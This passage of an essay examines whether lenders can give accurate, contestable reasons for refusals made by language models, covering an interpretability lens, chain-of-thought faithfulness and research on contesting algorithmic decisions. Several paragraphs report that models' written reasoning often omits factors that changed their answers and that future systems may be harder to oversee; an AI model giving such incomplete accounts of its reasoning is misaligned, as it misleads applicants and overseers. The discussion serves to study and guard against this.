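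These results restore some credibility to a model's own account of itself. A model can report some of its internal states, and those reports depend on the states that the J-lens reads. So if the lens detected a consideration during the decision, the model has at least a possible way to mention it in a later answer.

#### What the lens misses

The lens captured at most 10% of the total variation in a model's activity at any layer. This matters for a lender because a model may use a fact that the lens doesn't show, as one experiment suggests. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied one, so it was using that fact, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only when they asked the model to name the part of speech. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a similar result for Spanish, where an intervention disrupted the model's ability to report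 and reason about the language but not its automatic processing of it.

An applicant's age could work the same way. The model might automatically lower its assessment of older applicants without any word for age appearing in the lens. Finding "age" there would be good evidence that the model had the concept available, but the lender can't conclude from its absence that age had no effect. Asking the model about age afterward could itself make the word appear.

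The lens also reads only single tokens, so it might show "debt" but not "debt-to-income ratio above 43%", although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. A list containing "debt", "risk" and "short" doesn't show which of these words counted against the applicant, or whether they counted at all. In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the lens produces mostly noise.

The J-lens requires access to a model's internal states, which providers of closed models don't normally give customers. A lender using an open model could try it, and Hugging Face has reproduced a small example on an open model. Nobody seems to have published a test of the lens on credit or hiring decisions. The main experiments used conventional Claude models, so it is unclear how well the lens would work on a looped model.

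UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, warns that people may not be able to interpret the internal states of future systems as they can those of today's. The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would replace written reasoning.

### How much error an "accurate" reason could tolerate

Regulation B sets no acceptable error rate, and its wording leaves little room for one because each applicant is entitled to accurate reasons for their own refusal. If a lender refuses 100,000 people a year and its method identifies the right factors 95% of the time, it sends 5,000 inaccurate letters a year. The lender can't justify those letters by pointing out that the others were correct.

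The regulation is more flexible about which factors are listed, since its two accepted methods can produce different lists. But every factor on those lists lowered the applicant's score. The regulation therefore seems to allow a choice among factors that counted, but not listing one that had no effect or omitting one that was decisive. The GDPR's phrase "actually applied" suggests a similar limit, while some American courts are more forgiving of an employer's honest mistake.

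To validate its letters, a lender would need to know how often a factor named as a reason for refusing a loan had no effect on the decision. None of the methods described here comes with that figure. Chen and colleagues measured how often models left out an influence that had changed the answer, and the omission rates of 61% and 75% are far too high for a chain of thought to serve as proof on its own. The 88% for the J-lens measures whether a swap changed the model's words, not whether a listed reason was true.

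Suppose the chain gives the 47% ratio as the reason for a refusal. The lender can check this by changing the ratio to 42% throughout the file and running the model 20 times. If the model approves the loan every time, the lender can be 95% confident that the true approval rate for the altered file is at least 86%. With 100 approvals in 100 runs, that minimum rises to 97%. The lender should also run the original file the same number of times for comparison.

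This confirms the factor given in the chain of thought but won't reveal one missing from it, such as the sentence about religion in the example from Arcuschin and colleagues. To find a missing factor, the lender has to vary facts that don't appear in the model's output and that the lender's staff never mentioned.

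## Whether people can contest a decision with the explanation they get

An accurate explanation can still fail to help the person who receives it. Refused applicants may want to correct wrong data, change their circumstances so that they succeed next time (which researchers call recourse), or show that the decision was wrong or unlawful (contestability). Researchers often treat correcting data as part of contestability, but it requires simpler information.

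Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their debt ratio had been 43% instead of 47%. The lender has confirmed this by rerunning the model.

### Three uses of one true statement

The applicant can check the 47% ratio against their own records. If the lender left out regular overtime pay, and counting it would lower the ratio to about 42%, the applicant can ask the lender to reconsider.

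*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt ratio on file. A statement about the ratio helps her only because the ratio is the figure that happens to be wrong. If the bank had instead recorded her ten-year credit history as three years, a statement about debt wouldn't reveal the error. Huang and Grote propose a simpler solution, which is for the bank to show applicants their data and ask whether it is correct. To check the data, applicants need to know the inputs and how the bank calculated them, such as whether it counted overtime, but not how the model weighed them.

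The applicant has to reduce their debt payments to $1,720 a month, 43% of their basic pay of $4,000, to succeed next time. A US refusal letter doesn't have to give a target this clear. But the lender's rerun changed only this ratio, and by the next application the credit history will be longer, there may be a fifth enquiry, and the lender may have replaced the model. A promise to honour the 43% target for six months would help the applicant more than a description of the model's reasoning.

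The statement is least useful for showing that the refusal was unlawful, because it could be true of two different models. One refuses everyone with a ratio above 43%. The other applies that limit only in the applicant's postcode, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority, and allows up to 50% elsewhere. Both refuse the applicant at 47% and would approve them at 43%.

Rerunning the application with a different postcode would distinguish the two models without anyone having to read their internal states. The applicant would still have to show that the difference in treatment was unlawful. Written reasoning could help if it showed the model using the postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, but the experiments on hidden biases suggest that a chain of thought may leave this out.

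### Whether a strange result is enough to overturn a refusal

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that comparing a model's explanations with common sense to catch its mistakes doesn't give people sufficient grounds to overturn a decision.

Their argument starts from what makes a decision correct. A lender approves people whose probability of repaying is above a threshold τ. For someone with features x, such as a debt ratio and a credit history, the true probability is p(x). The lender has only an estimate, p̂, and a record of the features, x̃, and either may be wrong.

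- Correct decision: approve if p(x) > τ
- Actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

An applicant who wants to overturn a refusal has to show that the decision was wrong in their own case. Explanation tools mostly describe how the model treats slightly different applicants, so a surprising result proves only that there is an error somewhere among similar cases, which may not include the applicant's own.

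In one example, a model trained on German credit data refused someone a loan of 1,344 but would have approved 1,382. This doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong, even though it seems absurd that asking for 38 more would help. If two such similar applications deserve the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval. The explanation method LIME confirmed that a larger request raised this applicant's score. That is even weaker evidence against the refusal, because a score can be inaccurate and still fall on the correct side of the approval threshold.

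The third tool, Anchors, looks for conditions under which the model's decision almost never changes. For another applicant, these were a particular status of current account and a loan lasting more than 31 months. Someone might object that people with enough savings should get long loans anyway. Even if that is right, it proves only that the model is wrong about some people who meet those conditions and also have enough savings.

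The logic is sound, but the first example doesn't show how often real lending models behave this way. The researchers deliberately let that model grow without limit, and it was less accurate (about 68%) than approving every applicant would have been (about 70%).

Freiesleben and colleagues then list three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision.

1. **Equally good models disagree.** Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and other choices would have produced models that perform as well overall but decide some cases differently.
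2. **The data was wrong.** The applicant proves the true figures, and the model approves the loan when the lender enters them.
3. **The lender ignored decisive evidence.** The applicant supplies a relevant fact that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

For the first kind, the chance of error has a provable minimum. Suppose 30 of 100 equally good models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. A model picked at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

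That is a good reason to review the refusal but a weak reason to reverse it, since the refusal may well be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues seem more lenient here than they are with counterfactuals. The test is also impractical for large language models, because no lender could afford to train 100 of them. A lender could compare several models already on the market, but the proof requires models from the same training process.

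The second kind of evidence is the strongest because it relies on the assumption that the model is right when it has the right data, which a lender can hardly dispute about its own model. The third kind usually requires a person to assess it. A scorecard has no field for a job contract. A language model could read one, but its new answer would be as hard to explain as the first.

None of these grounds requires an account of the model's intermediate reasoning. Freiesleben and colleagues say that the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence, including a limited number of test runs on the model, and that relying on explanation tools alone is not an adequate effort to comply. Their position goes further than the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, in which the CJEU suggested that a counterfactual might be transparent enough.

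Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination off the list, which is an important gap. A model that predicts repayment accurately by using postcode as a proxy for ethnicity could pass all three tests.

### Evidence that should at least trigger a review

Huang and Grote start with discrimination and set a lower standard. They count a decision as contestable if the person can get enough evidence to trigger a review, even if that evidence isn't strong enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the German applicant could reasonably demand a review, even if it confirmed the refusal. The two papers are therefore more compatible than they first appear.

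A counterfactual can be powerful evidence when it involves a trait the decision-maker is not allowed to use. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer tells Kenji that he would have got the job with one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he were white. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if the one about experience involves a smaller change.

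It is difficult to get an employer to disclose a counterfactual that reveals discrimination, because many counterfactuals are true and the employer can choose a harmless one. Finding the revealing one may take many tests. For example, a model might reject a woman from an ethnic minority, and still reject her if only her ethnicity or only her sex were changed, but accept a white man with the same CV. Testing every combination of changes takes three tests for two traits and 31 for five.

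Huang and Grote would therefore let people query the model several times with changes they choose themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number of queries has to be limited, because enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private information about others.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a more detailed version, in which a refused person would have 30 days to request access and could then make up to 50 queries to the version of the model that made the decision. If changing a detail that shouldn't matter reversed the result, the person could appeal and the organisation would have to justify the difference. If a language model's answers vary, the applicant would need to repeat each test, and at 20 repetitions per test, 50 queries would cover only two changes.

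### Explanation or evidence

Stewart thinks people need evidence more than explanations, and supports this with 168 legal disputes over algorithms. In the disputes that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases. People without access succeeded in one of 11. Four people received detailed explanations but no access, and they all lost.

Stewart acknowledges that these figures can't show that access causes success, since lawyers tend to take cases they can already prove. The coding is also a problem because Stewart classified every case alone and, in borderline cases, counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims and no access if their claims stayed general. Weak cases were therefore more likely to end up in the group without access.

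Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues the opposite, that evidence isn't enough without reasons. Her main example is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected each time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the tests were discriminatory. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer in the family and wouldn't realise what the score meant.

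Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. This matters most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid. She argues that such institutions owe people the relevant rules and the reasons for them, as well as general information about what leads to success. They should also provide free expert help in using this information.

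A person contesting a decision doesn't usually need a detailed account of how it was made. For example, the Australian government wrongly accused people of welfare fraud because it assumed they had earned their annual income evenly through the year. Once the public knew the method, people with irregular work could challenge their debts without learning anything more about their own cases.

On this view, the lender would explain its 43% limit and the reason for it, much as Górski recommends. If the model doesn't follow that limit, the lender can offer only a rule that roughly matches the model's behaviour. Vredenburgh accepts approximate rules in some settings. But where an institution distributes serious harms or entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that leave people unable to understand how to meet the rules. She treats credit as an entitlement when she discusses US law, so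 her argument could rule out some lending models.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a right to an explanation. Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that what people want explanations for is difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems, and that we should judge the systems by their outcomes. According to a summary by the research group MINT (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation*, consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Huang and Grote reply that such alternatives leave out the individual's own agency.

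Behm's story supports both Stewart and Vredenburgh, since he needed the test result and someone who understood its significance. People affected by automated decisions seem to want both too. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that these people asked for help understanding decisions, support in contesting them, and clarity about who was responsible.

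### What people do with explanations

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority ran the largest of the experiments discussed here. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults and asked each to judge five hypothetical credit decisions. Two were correct, and three were refusals that contained different errors. Participants knew that the algorithm could make mistakes and earned money for right answers.

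The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four types of explanation. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its source and the average for past applicants. Another gave only the factors the algorithm used and their importance. A third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table leaves out the third type.

| Share of participants who | Saw all available data | Saw the factors used | Saw factors, data and exact rule |
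|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged a refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Challenged a refusal that relied too heavily on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged a refusal that ignored relevant factors | 51% | 40% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | 78% | 76% |

Nearly everyone could spot wrong data, because it contradicted the applicant's profile. People were much worse at spotting bad reasoning, and worst when they could see the exact rule. In one refusal based on bad reasoning, the algorithm disregarded an income of £280,000. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether it makes sense. At least 94% of the people who saw the plain list of data accepted each of the correct decisions, so they weren't just more suspicious.

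Seeing the algorithm's full rule made participants in the last group more confident and less accurate, which casts doubt on the assumption that applicants would be better off with a model's full reasoning. The algorithm was a simple decision tree, so the rule they saw was true and complete, which is more than a lender using latent reasoning could offer. However, they were judging invented cases, and someone with their own loan at stake might examine the rule more carefully or get advice.

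Other experiments measured what people like or consider fair. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people loan decisions with and without explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes this finding as a challenge to common assumptions about human involvement.

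In a study in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants chose the more useful of two pieces of feedback. In one example, a bank tells a refused applicant named Cora that it would have rejected her even if she had asked for $1,397 instead of $14,318. The longer version adds "because your Age is 57". Participants preferred the longer kind. In Cora's case it is also far more useful for a legal challenge, because it points to possible age discrimination. But participants were asked how useful the feedback was to the customer, so their preference doesn't show whether they noticed the possible discrimination.

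All these experiments used hypothetical decisions, so they don't show how many real applicants complain, correct their data or get a loan on the second attempt after reading an explanation.

### Remedies that need no account of the model

#### Human reconsideration

A human reviewer can consider new evidence, such as the job contract, and give their own reasons. The reviewer should preferably be someone who did not make the original decision. According to *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), research on procedural justice indicates that people consider an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker hears it.

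Explanations may be more useful to this reviewer than to the applicant. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) studied 48 people who made parole decisions alone, with an AI system's help, and with added explanations about fairness. The paper reports that the explanations made the decisions fairer. The study was small, and a loan officer would face different pressures.

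Reconsideration can also hide discrimination. If the lender uses the model with two limits, a reviewer who looks only at this file may confirm the refusal in good faith, not knowing that the lender approves similar people in other postcodes.

#### Access to the data

Showing applicants their data costs little, and the FCA experiment suggests that most people can use it. Applicants benefit most from seeing the data before the decision, when a correction can still prevent a refusal. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit agency normally has 30 days to investigate a disputed entry, but the Act doesn't require the lender to reconsider the loan afterwards. A duty to rerun the application with the corrected data would fix this.

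A lender that uses a language model should also show applicants the figures the model extracted from their documents. Otherwise, an applicant could confirm that the lender had the right payslips but never learn that the model had misread them.

#### Tests across many applicants

Comparing many applicants could expose the model with two limits, though neither remedy is likely to. The comparison would show that, among people with ratios between 43% and 50%, the model approves those in some postcodes and refuses those in others. Vredenburgh suggests that a suspicious pattern like this should oblige the organisation to justify its procedure.

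A single applicant usually can't run such a comparison, and lenders may lack the data too. US rules generally stop lenders from asking about ethnicity except for certain loans, such as mortgages, so anyone running the comparison may have to estimate applicants' ethnicity from their names and addresses.

A single applicant can sometimes start the process of contesting a decision. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its software automatically rejected older applicants. According to the commission's complaint, one woman was rejected, applied again with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details, and got an interview.

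Tests across many applicants don't by themselves get anyone a loan. But a regulator that discovered the two limits could order the lender to reconsider everyone it had refused in the affected postcodes with a ratio between 43% and 50%, even without knowing what happened inside the model.
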